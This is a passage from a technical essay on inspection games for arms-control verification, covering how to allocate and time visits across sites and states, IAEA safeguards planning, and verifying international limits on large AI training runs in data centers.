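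The answer changes if the three sites belong to three separate states. Deterring all three still takes 0.92 visits, but a state deterred at A cannot move its violation to B. With 0.5 visits, the inspector can deter either the first state or, using 0.42, the other two. Equalising would deter none of them. The better choice depends on how much harm each state's violation would do.

### Limits on visits to particular sites

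Treaties and plant operators may limit how often an inspector can visit a particular site. If the limit at A is 0.3 visits per period, a violation there is worth at least 4. The inspector can make another 0.07 visits at B to reduce the value of a violation there from 5 to 4. Any further visits to B or C would not reduce what the inspectee can gain, because the inspectee would violate at A.

In one example, Deutsch and colleagues consider seven sites where a violation gains 30, 25, 20, 18, 12, 10 and 7. Each unit of inspection effort at a site lowers the value of a violation there by 1, so 122 units deter violations everywhere. They then limit the fourth site to 8 units and the fifth to 7. A violation at the fourth site is still worth at least 10 under this limit. Since 55 units are enough to lower the value at every site to 10 or less, any further effort is useless. The limit at the fifth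 site has no additional effect, because inspectors can still lower the value of a violation there to 5.

In the same example, a larger budget can reduce the amount that inspection saves the inspector. Deutsch and colleagues describe this as a variant of Braess's paradox, in which adding capacity to a network can leave its users worse off. Each unit of effort saves the inspector 10 at the first site and 20 at the second, but only if the violation takes place there. With slightly under 5 units, the inspectee always violates at the first site, where all the effort is, and inspection saves about 50. With slightly over 5 units, the inspectee violates at the second site a third of the time. Almost all the effort is still at the first, so the saving falls to about 33. It returns to 50 only when the budget reaches 7.5.

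Deutsch and colleagues conclude that an inspector offered a budget between 5 and 7.5 would rather keep 5. This doesn't always follow, because their calculation leaves out the harm that a violation does when nobody inspects. That harm doesn't affect the equilibrium, but it does affect the inspector's payoff. If a violation does over 50 units more harm at the first site than at the second, the inspector gains from having some violations move to the second site, even though inspection saves less. The paradox also requires both sides to choose at the same time. An inspector that can commit to leaving part of its budget unused cannot be worse off with a larger budget.

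### Security games

Commitment is standard in *Stackelberg security games*, which researchers developed to protect places such as airports and ports from attack. A defender announces or reveals how likely it is to guard each target, and an attacker studies the pattern before choosing where to strike. The mathematics is close to that of inspector leadership, but many of these models assume that the attacker will strike somewhere, so the defender tries to minimize the harm.

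When the inspector has an average of 0.5 visits to divide among sites A, B and C, an undeterred violator finds A and B equally attractive. Suppose an undetected violation causes the inspector a loss of 100 at A and 20 at B, and a visit prevents the whole loss. If both sides choose at the same time, the violator goes to A one time in six and the inspector loses 25 on average. An inspector that moves first can shift a tiny amount of effort from B to A. The violator then always prefers B, where a violation does less damage, and the inspector's expected loss falls to about 17.

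An arms inspector might find this approach hard to defend in public, since it amounts to choosing which site the state will misuse. It makes more sense for an airport, which has no agreement with the attacker.

Large problems need special methods because the number of possible plans grows quickly with the number of sites and teams. Ten teams can cover ten of a hundred sites in about 17 trillion ways. But an attacker choosing one site cares only about the probability of meeting a team there, so the defender can work with a hundred probabilities and turn them into a schedule afterwards. *Inspection Games with Incomplete Information and Heterogeneous Resources* traces two well-known algorithms, DOBSS and ERASER, to games in which the defender doesn't know what type of attacker it faces. The paper also describes a model in which a defender buys a mix of patrols within a budget, then deploys them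 along the routes an illegal logger might take.

Security games have had more practical use than most arms-control inspection games. Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using software based on DOBSS in 2007 to schedule road checkpoints and dog patrols, and the US air marshals and Coast Guard later adopted related programs. The number of attacks these schedules deter is hard to measure because attacks are rare with or without them.

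### Inspectors and instruments that differ

McCann and Dahan's model gives scanners, dogs and human inspectors different detection rates, whereas most models of this kind treat all inspections as equally good. A smuggler distributes items of different value among locations with limited room, and the inspector assigns at most one resource to each location. Each player knows its own resources but knows only the probabilities of what the other has.

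The inspector should rotate its equipment among sites. Suppose two ports are equally useful to a smuggler, and the inspector has one scanner that finds 90% of contraband and another that finds 30%. If each scanner stays in one port, the smuggler uses the port with the weaker scanner and faces a 30% risk. If the inspector draws lots each day to decide which scanner goes where, the risk is 60% at both ports. On a larger scale, McCann and Dahan's solution similarly divides the locations into zones and rotates the resources so that every location within a zone has the same detection probability. Some locations may get no inspection.

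They also found that the equilibrium strategies don't depend on how good the inspector's equipment is, and concluded that the inspector gains nothing by keeping its detection rates secret. This conclusion depends on two features of the model that arms control often lacks. First, the smuggler has to ship its goods whatever the risk, whereas a state can decide to comply after learning how good the inspector's methods are. Second, the smuggler can't use knowledge of the scanner to make an item harder to find, but a state that knows a camera misses any theft of less than 30% of an assembly's fuel pins can take slightly less than that.

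McCann and Dahan applied the model to drug shipments through ports in California and Florida, using seizure records and container traffic. They calculated that better information about shipment sizes could raise the value of drugs seized by up to $20 million a year in California and $7.4 million in Florida. These figures come from a model rather than a trial, but an inspector can use them to compare spending on intelligence with spending on more scanners.

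### One state at random, or a little everywhere

So far the inspector has only chosen whether to make a visit, but an inspector can also choose how much effort to put into it, such as sending two people for a week or ten for a month. *The optimal distribution of IAEA inspection effort* (Kilgour and Avenhaus, 1994), a report for Canada's foreign ministry, examined how to divide effort among states. According to *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (Kolokoltsov and Yang, 2015), Kilgour and Avenhaus's 1994 model still had the inspector choose only whether to inspect each inspectee. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* (Avenhaus and Kilgour, 2004) then allowed the inspector to divide a fixed amount of effort in any proportion between two independent inspectees.

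Their result depends on the *detection function*, which gives the probability of detecting a violation for each amount of effort. If the function is *concave*, meaning each extra unit of effort adds less than the one before, the inspector should spread its effort over both inspectees in fixed amounts. If it is *convex*, meaning each extra unit adds more than the one before, the inspector should choose one inspectee at random and spend all its effort there.

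Random sampling has diminishing returns. Suppose two states each store 1,000 containers and may have emptied ten of them. An inspector with 259 checks who uses them all in one state has a 95% chance of detecting a violation there. If the inspector chooses the state by tossing a coin, each state faces a 47.5% chance of detection. If the inspector divides the checks equally, each faces about a 75% chance. Only the equal split would therefore meet a deterrence threshold of 60%.

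Returns to inspection time can increase when a visit requires a long setup. Suppose a team needs four days to travel and set up its instruments, and each working day after that has a 30% chance of exposing a violation. If the inspector divides ten days equally between two states, it has one working day in each and a 30% chance of detecting a violation there. If it spends all ten days in one state chosen at random, it has six working days and an 88% chance of detecting a violation in that state. Each state is equally likely to be chosen, so a violation in either one has a 44% chance of being detected.

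This detection function is not convex throughout, because once the team has set up, each further day adds less than the one before. With twenty days, the inspector should therefore spend ten in each state, which gives a detection probability of 88% in both. Spending all twenty in one state chosen at random would give each only 50%. The best plan can change with the budget even when the methods stay the same. With a small budget, the inspectorate may need to choose at random which states to visit instead of covering them all.

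The two plans also differ in how much the inspector can reveal. The inspector can publish a fixed division in full, because a state that knows it will get 130 random checks still doesn't know which containers will be opened. Under the concentrated plan, a state that learns the result of the draw before the visit can safely cheat whenever the team is going elsewhere.

Avenhaus and Kilgour also found that rules that fix the distribution of effort in advance can be significantly inefficient. Suppose each day of inspection has a 10% chance of exposing a violation, and two states have deterrence thresholds of 0.9 and 0.2. The inspector needs 22 days in the first state and three in the second, for a total of 25. If a treaty requires equal effort in both, the inspector needs 44 days. Where returns to effort increase, the same rule would also prevent the inspector from concentrating its effort.

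Later models cover more inspectees. *An inspection game with multiple inspectees* (2007) extends the two-state case to many countries and proposes a method for assigning staff to individual facilities. Kolokoltsov and Yang drop the assumption that inspectees are independent. In their model, one inspector covers a very large population, the detection function is concave, and the inspector sees only how common each level of violation is. When violations become more common or more serious, the inspector spends more, up to its budget, and spreads the effort uniformly, so one inspectee's violations add to the risk for all the others. The model fits taxpayers better than states, since an inspector can usually tell which state it suspects.

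The Chemical Weapons Convention requires inspectors to choose some chemical plants at random, so its members have had to decide how likely each plant is to be chosen. Sengupta and Hassan (2018), in *Optimal Site Selection Strategy for Inspection Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, report that a plant's chance of being selected depends partly on its country's chance, which depends on how many plants the country has declared. They also report a debate about this method of selection.

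Such a rule can have a large effect. Suppose one country has 100 plants and another has one. If inspectors first choose a country with equal probability and then a plant within it, the single plant gets half of all visits, 100 times as many as each plant in the larger country. If they choose directly from the list of 101 plants, all have the same chance. When the gain and the penalty are the same everywhere, every plant needs the same visit probability under the deterrence formula, which supports choosing from the list. The country with the large chemical industry would then receive nearly all the inspections and might well object.

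### How the IAEA sets its effort for each state

From the late 1980s, the IAEA based its work at declared sites on the Safeguards Criteria, which set how often inspectors visited each type of facility and how much they checked, according to the amount and kind of nuclear material. Similar reactors in different countries would get similar inspections. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) explains how the agency has been moving from this system to a *state-level concept*, which considers a state's nuclear activities and capabilities as a whole. By then, 53 states had individual inspection plans.

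When the agency draws up a plan for a state under a comprehensive agreement, it begins with *acquisition path analysis*. Its analysts list every technically plausible way the state could obtain material for a weapon. In one of the agency's examples, a state diverts used fuel from a declared reactor, separates the plutonium in a shielded laboratory at a declared research reactor, and turns it into metal at a secret plant. The analysts then set an objective for each step, such as detecting the diversion of the fuel, and choose inspections or other measures to meet it.

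According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), analysts now also estimate how long each path would take, using standard times for a model secret facility. They class each path as taking two years or less, between two and five years, or five years or more. Paths that are shorter or involve more sensitive material get higher detection goals. In *PATHFINDER*, Vincze, Mesojedec and colleagues (2026) describe software that turns these goals into the minimum frequency and intensity of the agency's activities.

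A path has several steps, and the inspector needs to detect only one of them. *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*, by Listner, Canty and colleagues, multiplies the miss probabilities of the steps to get the miss probability for the whole path. If the probabilities of detecting the three steps in the example are 50%, 20% and 10%, the overall detection probability is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 64%. The inspector could reach 90% by raising the first probability to 86% without changing the other two. A measure aimed at a step that several paths share improves the coverage of all of them, and the IAEA takes this into account when it sets priorities. The multiplication assumes that the chances are independent, so it may overstate the overall probability if a state that has deceived one kind of check has also prepared for the others.

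Listner and colleagues then treat the choice of path as a game. They represent forms of material as points in a network, connected by four kinds of link: diversion, misuse of a declared plant, secret processing and secret import. Experts grade each link from 0 (very attractive to the state) to 3 (very unattractive) for technical difficulty, time and cost. A link's length is the average of its three grades, and a path's length is the sum of its links' lengths. The shortest path is worth 1 to the state if it succeeds, and a path twice as long is worth 0.5. Software then finds the equilibrium between the state's paths and the inspector's possible combinations of objectives. By raising the inspector's spending limit step by step, it can find the cheapest combination that leads the state to comply.

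If the penalty for detection is also 1 and there are no false alarms, the shortest path has a deterrence threshold of 0.5 and the longer one a threshold of 0.33. These numbers can help inspectors divide effort within a state but are much less useful for comparing states, because the best path in every state is worth 1, whether it would take an advanced nuclear power a few months or a beginner a decade. *Acquisition Path Analysis Modeling Using the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (Stein, Rezniczek and colleagues, 2016) applies this kind of model to the nuclear agreement with Iran.

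The model also needs detection probabilities for secret facilities, and Listner and colleagues call estimating them an unsolved task. They consider four methods:

- The simplest borrows the 90% that the agency can achieve at declared sites and scales it down in proportion to effort, so half the measures give 45%. They concede that this can hardly be validated.
- A Bayesian method starts from the probability that a state is running a secret programme and updates it as evidence arrives. To avoid discrimination it would have to start from the same probability for every state, which they admit "hardly reflects reality".
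- Counting past cases gives few data points. It also requires the number of violations that nobody detected.
- The last method adds up the possible errors at five stages of intelligence work, from planning to reporting. If each stage has a 10% chance of losing the evidence, the overall miss probability is 41%, but somebody still has to estimate the 10%.

The first method would also assume away any difference between concentrating and spreading effort. If detection is exactly proportional to effort, both plans give each state the same detection probability.

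In practice, the IAEA seems to have avoided this problem. *Performance Targets for IAEA Detection of Undeclared Nuclear Activities* (Arno, 2022) reports that IAEA presentations suggested targets for undeclared activities based on how often the agency carries out particular analyses and visits. The agency can check whether it has met a target such as "two reviews a year", but calculating a path's miss probability from that target also requires an estimate of how likely a review is to detect activity on that path.

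### Equal treatment and effective inspection

*IAEA Safeguards System Implementing the State Level Concept*, a joint account of the new system, traces the state-level concept to concerns about effectiveness. Some governments worried more about fairness. In discussing Russia's objections, the Carnegie Endowment (2012) mentions a complaint that the IAEA applied double standards by treating Iran harshly for failing to report nuclear activities, but making no finding of non-compliance in 2005 against South Korea, which had not reported enriching uranium with a laser. The same commentary notes that many Western experts considered Iran's record of deception far worse, and that the South Korean case had little to do with state-level planning itself.

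The IAEA held six technical meetings with member states in 2014 and then tried to limit its own discretion in writing. Its supplementary document lists six factors that can affect a state's plan:

1. the type of safeguards agreement and the agency's latest conclusion about the state
2. the state's nuclear industry and technical capabilities
3. the quality of its system for keeping account of nuclear material
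4. the agency's ability to use particular measures there
5. the state's cooperation with the agency
6. the agency's experience of inspecting it

According to the document, the list is exhaustive, political considerations are excluded, and path analysis involves no judgement about what a state intends. The second factor is fairly easy to assess by a common standard, but the fifth is harder because a state that insists on its legal rights may look uncooperative to one official and careful to another.

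The agency also promised that the new plans were meant to improve inspections within individual countries, not to shift effort from some groups of countries to others. In Avenhaus and Kilgour's terms, this looks like a prior constraint on the distribution of effort. It reassures states that they won't be inspected more because their neighbours are inspected less, but it may also prevent the agency from moving inspectors to where they would deter most.

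So far the changes have been small. By mid-2025 the agency had applied its refined method to 45 states, all of which it had already concluded were using all their nuclear material peacefully. It reported that almost all would have the same number of field activities or fewer, and that a few needed a limited increase. The agency says that the method lets it "differentiate between States without discrimination". That claim will face a harder test when the agency extends the method to states for which it has not reached this conclusion, because a decision to inspect them more is likely to cause more offence.

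The dispute was still going on in 2021, when *Lexical History of the State level Concept* retold the concept's history to try to make the debate less toxic. The EU told the IAEA's board that it supports the concept as a way to make safeguards more efficient and effective. At the 2026 NPT review conference, Russia's representative called state-level plans "merely an experiment" until the agency's board has received a full report and made a decision (*Statement by Mr. Mikhail Kondratenkov*). Yet the IAEA's 2025 report names Russia among the 13 countries whose experts helped develop the standards for path analysis. Russia's present complaint thus seems to be mainly about who has the authority to approve the system and what information the agency may rely on.

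"Equal treatment" of states can mean several things. Inspectors could make the same number of visits to every state, or aim for the same detection probability wherever the same material is present, as the Safeguards Criteria roughly did. Path analysis applies the same rules to every state but gives different results for states with different capabilities. The deterrence formula would make violation equally unprofitable for every state, but the inspector would have to estimate how much each government wants a weapon and how much it fears the penalty. The IAEA has promised not to make such political judgements. *Deterrence, technology, and the sensible distribution of arms control verification resources* (2011) cites the treaty's original emphasis on objectivity to argue for a formal, quantified approach to distributing effort among states. A published formula would at least let states see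 how the inspector had reached its decision, though they could still dispute its inputs.

The inspector may also want to treat sites or states more equally than its best estimates suggest, because those estimates may be wrong. In the first example, 0.92 visits per period deter all violations if the gain at site C is 1. If the gain is really 5, a visit probability of 0.09 leaves a violation there worth 3.6 to the inspectee, who will then violate at the site the inspector considered least important. Giving C the same visit probability as B would prevent this and raise the total to 1.17 visits per period. An inspector that has misjudged a state before may consider the extra quarter of a visit per period worthwhile.

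## When to inspect

After dividing visits among sites, an inspector must still decide when to make them. Suppose it can visit a site once in the next four months. If it always visits in the same month, the inspectee can cheat safely in the other three.

Dresher studied this problem in 1962 for an inspector who can examine a fixed number of items or events, such as products from an arms factory's assembly line or tremors under a test ban. In general terms, the inspector has *m* visits to spread over *T* periods. The inspectee violates at most once, sees every visit and knows how many remain. A visit exposes the violation if and only if both occur in the same period.

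### Dresher's game

It is convenient to measure payoffs in units of the gain *g*. An undetected violation then brings the inspectee 1, and a detected one costs it *b* = *c*/*g*. Dresher set *b* at 1 and made the game zero-sum, so the inspector wins whatever the inspectee loses. Let *v*(*T*, *m*) be the inspector's expected payoff with *T* periods and *m* visits left. In the first of these periods the two sides play the following game, which shows the inspector's payoffs:

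| | Inspectee complies | Inspectee violates |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspector visits** | *v*(*T* − 1, *m* − 1) | *b* |
| **Inspector stays away** | *v*(*T* − 1, *m*) | −1 |

Two of the entries are values of shorter games, so the solution works backward from the end. If no visits are left, the inspectee violates safely and *v* = −1. If there is a visit for every remaining period, the inspectee complies and *v* = 0.

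With *b* = 1, a single visit and two periods left, the inspector's expected payoff is −*p* if the inspectee complies now, because a visit now leaves the last period free for cheating, and *p* − (1 − *p*) if the inspectee violates now. The two are equal at *p* = 1/3, which gives a value of −1/3. Putting that value into the table for three periods gives *p* = 1/4 and a value of −1/2. For four periods, *p* is 1/5 and the value is −3/5.

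Von Stengel found a formula that makes these steps unnecessary. Write C(*T*, *i*) for the number of ways to choose *i* periods out of *T*, and let

*s*(*T*, *m*) = C(*T*, 0)*b*<sup>*m*</sup> + C(*T*, 1)*b*<sup>*m*−1</sup> + … + C(*T*, *m*).

When the inspector has at least one visit left, but too few for every period, the probability of a visit in the first period and the value of the game are

*p* = *s*(*T* − 1, *m* − 1)/*s*(*T*, *m*) and *v* = −C(*T* − 1, *m*)/*s*(*T*, *m*).

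With four periods, two visits and *b* = 1, *s*(4, 2) is 1 + 4 + 6 = 11 and *s*(3, 1) is 1 + 3 = 4. The inspector therefore visits in the first period with probability 4/11, and the value of the game is −3/11. The second visit cuts the inspectee's expected gain by more than half.

An inspector with one visit uses it in each of the first three periods with an overall probability of 1/5 and in the fourth with probability 2/5. The fourth is more likely because a visit then leaves no later period in which a violation would be safe. In general, the last period is 1 + *b* times as likely as each of the others, so a heavier penalty makes the inspector more likely to wait until the last period.

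An inspectee facing this plan can avoid any risk of detection by waiting for the visit and violating afterwards. This succeeds whenever the visit comes in the first three periods, which has a probability of 3/5. The average payoff from violating at once is also 3/5, since it succeeds four times in five and fails once.

### Violations the inspector did not see

The calculation assumes that both sides know which shorter game they are in. That seems wrong, because an inspector that stayed away last month doesn't know whether the inspectee cheated.

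In Dresher's game, the inspector does not need to know whether the inspectee has already used its one violation. If it has, it will comply from then on, and nothing the inspector does can change the result. The inspector's choice matters only if the violation is still to come, so the inspector can always assume that it is and use the period-by-period solution.

Von Stengel shows that the inspector can use the same visit probabilities when the inspectee can violate several times, and that they never depend on how many violations the inspector has missed. Suppose the inspectee plans two thefts of plutonium, the first worth 1 and the second, which completes a bomb, worth 5. With four periods, one visit and *b* = 1, adding the second theft lowers the inspector's expected payoff from −3/5 to −13/5, but the probability of a visit in the first period is still 1/5.

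This result requires the penalty to be proportional to the gain, so that the inspectee loses 1 if caught at the first theft and 5 if caught at the second. Von Stengel proves that no other penalty rule makes the plan independent of past violations. Real penalties may well differ. If other governments would impose the same sanctions for either theft, the second offers a larger gain for the same penalty, and the inspector would want to know whether the first had taken place.

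Where the rule holds, an inspector with 12 visits to make in 52 weeks can find its plan by solving at most 624 two-by-two games, even though it has more than 200 billion possible schedules.

### A quota that runs out

Dresher's inspector counts a detected violation as a win. Von Stengel also solves the game for an inspector that prefers compliance to catching a cheat, with and without a binding commitment to its plan. Commitment prevents violations in the one-period game but only postpones them when there are several periods. The inspector announces the same inspection probabilities it would use without commitment, and the inspectee complies as long as any visits remain. Once they run out, it violates in the next period.

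In the running example, *g* = 10 and *c* = 40, so *b* is 4. An inspector with one visit in four periods uses it before the last period with probability 3/8, after which the inspectee cheats without risk. If the inspector loses 60 from an undetected violation and 10 from a detected one, its expected loss from violations is 22.5 with commitment and about 47 without.

The trouble comes from the inspectee's ability to count visits. If it could not see them, the inspector could give every period the same chance of a visit, *m*/*T*. The next table compares what the inspectee expects to gain over four periods, in units of *g*:

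| Visits | *b* = 1, visible | *b* = 1, hidden | *b* = 4, visible | *b* = 4, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |

Avenhaus and Krieger prove that, for any number of periods, the inspectee does better when it can see the visits, unless there are enough visits to cover every period.

An inspector whose visits are visible can avoid the problem by deciding at random each period whether to visit, regardless of past visits. The deterrence threshold in the running example is 0.2, so a visit probability just above 0.2 in every period deters violation throughout. This takes about 0.8 visits on average, fewer than the single fixed visit that leaves the inspectee an expected gain of 0.38. Random visits work better because the inspectee can't use a past visit to predict whether another will come in the next period.

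Krieger and Avenhaus (2018), in *Optimal Scheduling of Inspections*, compare two games that differ only in whether the treaty fixes the actual number of visits or the expected number. They conclude that fixing the actual number has no deterrent effect. This is correct in the model, but the table suggests that it matters less in practice. With three visits in four periods and *b* = 4, the inspectee gains less than a hundredth of *g* by cheating, which almost any unmodelled drawback would outweigh.

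They also warn that fixing only the expected number of visits may take more effort. The workload is certainly uneven at a single site. If the probability of a visit is 0.2 in each period, the inspector makes no visit in 41% of four-period spans but must be ready to make four. This matters less for an agency with many sites. If it draws separately for each of 100 sites, it will make about 80 visits in four periods, and the total will be between 72 and 88 roughly two-thirds of the time.

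### Diamond's game of hidden visits

In Dresher's game, a violation can be detected only in the period when it occurs. At a nuclear plant, however, stolen plutonium stays missing, so a thorough stocktaking at the end of the year should reveal the loss. An earlier visit shortens the delay between the theft and its detection.

Diamond's 1982 model of equipment failure fits this situation. The inspectee chooses when in the year to start a violation, and the inspector chooses when to make one *interim inspection*, a less thorough visit between two annual stocktakings. The inspectee cannot observe the visit. It wants to maximize the time between the start of the violation and its detection, and the inspector wants to minimize it.

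A fixed date cannot be an equilibrium, because the inspectee would start just after it. To find the right random plan, let *h*(*t*) be the probability density of a visit at time *t*, with the year running from 0 to 1. If the inspectee postpones its start by one day, it normally loses one day of undetected violation. But if the visit falls on that day, the inspectee escapes it and gains the whole rest of the year, 1 − *t*. The loss and the expected gain balance when

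*h*(*t*)(1 − *t*) = 1, or *h*(*t*) = 1/(1 − *t*).

The visit therefore becomes more likely as the year goes on, until the probabilities add up to 1 at 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the way through the year. After that date neither side acts, because the stocktaking is too close. The inspectee starts on the first day with probability 1/e, about 37%, and otherwise at a random time before the cut-off. The expected delay is also 1/e of a year, or 4.4 months.

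If the inspectee can see the visit when it happens, the inspector's best date is the middle of the year. The inspectee can start at once or right after the visit, and the delay is six months either way. With more visits, the inspector should space visible ones evenly. The formulas in Avenhaus and Krieger's monograph give these expected delays:

| Visits per year | Visible | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
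| 1 | 6.0 months | 4.4 months |
| 2 | 4.0 months | 2.6 months |
| 3 | 3.0 months | 1.8 months |
| 12 | 0.9 months | 0.5 months |

When there are many visits, keeping the dates secret helps almost as much as doubling the number of visits. But Diamond's solution for several visits is fragile because it uses one random number to set all the dates. With two visits, for example, a draw of 0.5 puts the first on day 79 and the second on day 236. An inspectee that knew the method and learned the date of the first visit could work out the second.

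Inspections that are more likely to miss violations should come earlier. Suppose a visible visit misses half of all violations. A violation that starts on the first day will run until the end of the year half the time, so the inspector has to visit earlier to shorten the delay when the visit does catch it. The best date for the visit is a third of the way through the year, and the expected delay rises to eight months. With a hidden visit, Rothenstein and Zamir's formula gives 7.3 months. False alarms matter much less. With perfect detection, a false-alarm probability of 5% lengthens the expected delay by only a day and a half.

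### Playing for time and critical time

Avenhaus and Krieger call Diamond's approach *playing for time*, since every day of delay matters and there is no deadline. Other models, such as Dresher's game, have a critical time, and detection succeeds only if it happens in the same period as the violation. Avenhaus and Krieger trace both approaches to the IAEA's safeguards objective, where "early detection" appears in one place and "timely detection" in another.

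The deadlines for detection come from the agency's conversion times, which range from about a week for plutonium metal to a year for low-enriched uranium. In a playing-for-time game, detecting the theft of plutonium metal after two months instead of four improves the inspector's payoff, but either way the state has had time to make the parts of a bomb.

Avenhaus and Krieger (2010), in *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, solve one small problem by both standards. An inspector can make a single visit at the end of the first, second or third quarter, and a stocktaking follows at the end of the year. The state can start a violation at the beginning of any quarter, and the visits are hidden. For the critical-time version, the deadline is one quarter. The two solutions have different strengths:

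| | Playing for time | Critical time |
|---|---|---|
| Visit after first quarter | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Visit after second quarter | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Visit after third quarter | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Longest expected delay | 5.5 months | 6 months |
| Lowest chance of detection within a quarter | 1/6 | 1/3 |

Equal probabilities are a good choice for an inspector unsure which standard applies. They add half a month to the longest expected delay but double the lowest chance of meeting the deadline. Avenhaus and Krieger reach a similar conclusion by combining the two games. They find that, when payoffs are scaled to match, an inspector that deters violation under the critical-time standard also deters it under the other.

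They nevertheless prefer playing-for-time models in practice, because other governments may need weeks or months to react to a detected violation, which can be much longer than the conversion time. Critical-time models also require values for the gain and the penalty, which practitioners haven't estimated.

Slow government reactions are a reason to set an earlier deadline for detection. If governments need three months to act and the conversion takes twelve, the inspector has nine months to find the violation. If the conversion takes ten days, no visit can come soon enough to stop it, and inspection can deter it only through the prospect of a later penalty.

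### Unannounced inspections in practice

Avenhaus and Krieger wrote their 2010 study for the European Commission, whose nuclear inspectorate, Euratom, works alongside the IAEA. Under an arrangement between the two bodies, the IAEA was to add a few unannounced interim inspections to Euratom's regular ones.

One example is a store for used fuel beside the Emsland power plant in Lingen, Germany, with room for 125 loaded casks. At stores of this type, inspectors took stock once a year and made a routine visit every three months, mainly to check a random sample of the seals on the casks. Each seal took about five minutes to check, and a one-day visit left two or three hours for the work, enough for about 30 seals. If the store is full and the state has broken one seal, such a visit has a 24% chance of finding it. At that detection rate, the best date for a single visible interim inspection each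 year is 2.3 months into the year, and the expected delay is 9.7 months. Electronic seals that inspectors could read from outside the hall would allow larger samples and expose staff to less radiation.

As Avenhaus and Krieger reconstruct the rule, the number of unannounced visits was set to give every store at least a 20% chance of one each year. Germany had 16 stores and received four visits. If inspectors choose a store at random for each visit and may return to the same one, four visits give each store a chance of about 23%, while three would give 18%. Avenhaus and Krieger found no stated reason for the 20%. They would prefer to assume the same ratio of penalty to gain for every EU state and calculate the number of visits from that.

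For states with only one unannounced visit a year, Avenhaus and Krieger advise authorities who cannot agree on a model to use the one with the longest expected delay, to be on the safe side. In that model, the operator sees each visit and then decides whether to start, while the inspector can come on any day. The best plan is a fixed date, so the inspector loses nothing by announcing the visit in advance. Avenhaus and Krieger admit that this isn't intuitive. The inspector may still choose the date at random, provided that the average date stays the same.

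The advice holds only if the operator can see the visit anyway. If it can't, announcing the date of a perfect inspection lengthens the expected delay from 4.4 months to six. If the gain from a violation grows steadily with time, the penalty needed for deterrence then rises from 37% to 50% of a year's gain.

Announcing visit dates is much worse when detection has a short deadline. Twelve evenly spaced visits a year leave about four weeks between them. A state that needs ten days to convert its plutonium can start right after one visit and finish before the next, so the inspector has no chance of detecting it in time. If the inspector instead divides the year into 36 periods of about ten days and visits in each with probability 1/3, it still makes 12 visits on average. A perfect inspection at the end of each chosen period would give a one in three chance of timely detection, whether or not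 the state can see the earlier visits.

The inspector can also choose between frequent quick visits and fewer thorough ones. In an example from Avenhaus and Krieger's monograph, a state has to falsify three of 100 items to get a significant quantity, and the inspector wants an expected delay of 2.9 months with visible visits. Three visits a year are too few even if they never miss. With four or more, the inspector can reduce the sample at each visit:

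| Visits per year | Items checked per visit | Items checked per year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 160 |
| 5 | 28 | 140 |
| 6 | 22 | 132 |
| 7 | 18 | 126 |

The fifth visit saves 20 checks over the year, and the sixth saves eight. Five visits are therefore cheapest if the fixed cost of a visit, such as travel, is between the cost of eight checks and the cost of 20.

### The critical time of a training run

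*Timely inspection and deterrence* ties the critical time to the agreement's objectives. Suppose an agreement bans training AI models above a certain scale so that no such model exists. Training gradually adjusts a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Once the training run ends, the developer can copy the weights and hide them. The inspector therefore has to find the run early enough for somebody to stop it before it finishes.

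The length of the run depends on how much computation it needs, how many chips the developer uses and how fast they work. The critical time is this length minus the time needed to confirm the finding and halt the run. Suppose the banned run takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations, each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second, and confirming and halting take a week.

Training goes on throughout the run, so a visit on any day within the critical time may expose it. Assume that visits come at random with the same chance every day and that each misses the run with probability 0.5, independently of the others. The last column shows how often the inspector would have to come on average to reach a detection probability of 0.2, the threshold in the running example:

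| Chips | Length of run | Critical time | Average interval between visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 289 days | 282 days | 630 days |
| 30,000 | 96 days | 89 days | 200 days |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 22 days | 50 days |
| 1,000,000 | 3 days | None | No rate is enough |

Nuclear conversion time depends largely on chemistry and metalworking, whereas a developer can shorten a training run by adding chips. The inspector therefore has to base its schedule on the most chips the inspectee could use together, not the number it normally uses for one job. If the agreement bans a level of capability rather than an amount of computation, better training methods will also shorten the critical time, perhaps without the inspector knowing.

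The end of the run may also be too late a deadline. Developers usually save copies of the weights during training so that a hardware fault doesn't destroy weeks of work. If an inspector stops the run at 90%, the developer may still have a nearly finished model and could complete it elsewhere. If the copy saved 60% of the way through the 29-day run is already good enough for the developer's purpose, the critical time falls from 22 days to about 10, and the inspector has to come every 23 days on average. But if the agreement aims only to prevent the use of such models, the inspector also has the time the developer spends on testing and further training before release.

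The assumed miss probability of 0.5 could be far too low. A developer that sees inspectors at the gate can pause the run, load a permitted job and resume when they leave. Inspectors who examine only what the chips are doing at that moment would then nearly always miss the run, and visiting more often would hardly help.

Tamper-proof records of past computing jobs would make pausing less useful, because the inspector could check what had run before it arrived. The inspector could also use them to find a run that had already ended. That would be too late to stop the model from being built, but the prospect of a penalty could still deter the developer from starting.

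## Finding prohibited work among many legitimate data centers

An inspector inside a data center can count the chips, trace the cables and check the seals on the doors, but has almost no way to tell whether the chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a banned model. A visit alone therefore has a miss probability close to 1 for prohibited work on permitted chips.

Suppose a visit has a 1% chance of exposing a prohibited job. To reach the running example's deterrence threshold of 0.2, the inspector would have to visit a single site 23 times in each period, and even that assumes each visit's chance of detection is independent of the others.

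Inspectors at a nuclear store sample containers. In a data center, the nearest equivalent to a container is a *workload record*, a stored or cryptographically committed trace of one computing job. An inspector who can pick records afterwards doesn't need to be present while the job runs. Visits are still useful, mainly to check that nobody has bypassed or altered the recording equipment.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem into two parts. The inspector has to verify that the declared uses of computing follow the rules, and that there are no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centers. Sampling records deals with the first part, but it helps with the second only if the records cover everything the chips did.

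### From network cable to verdict

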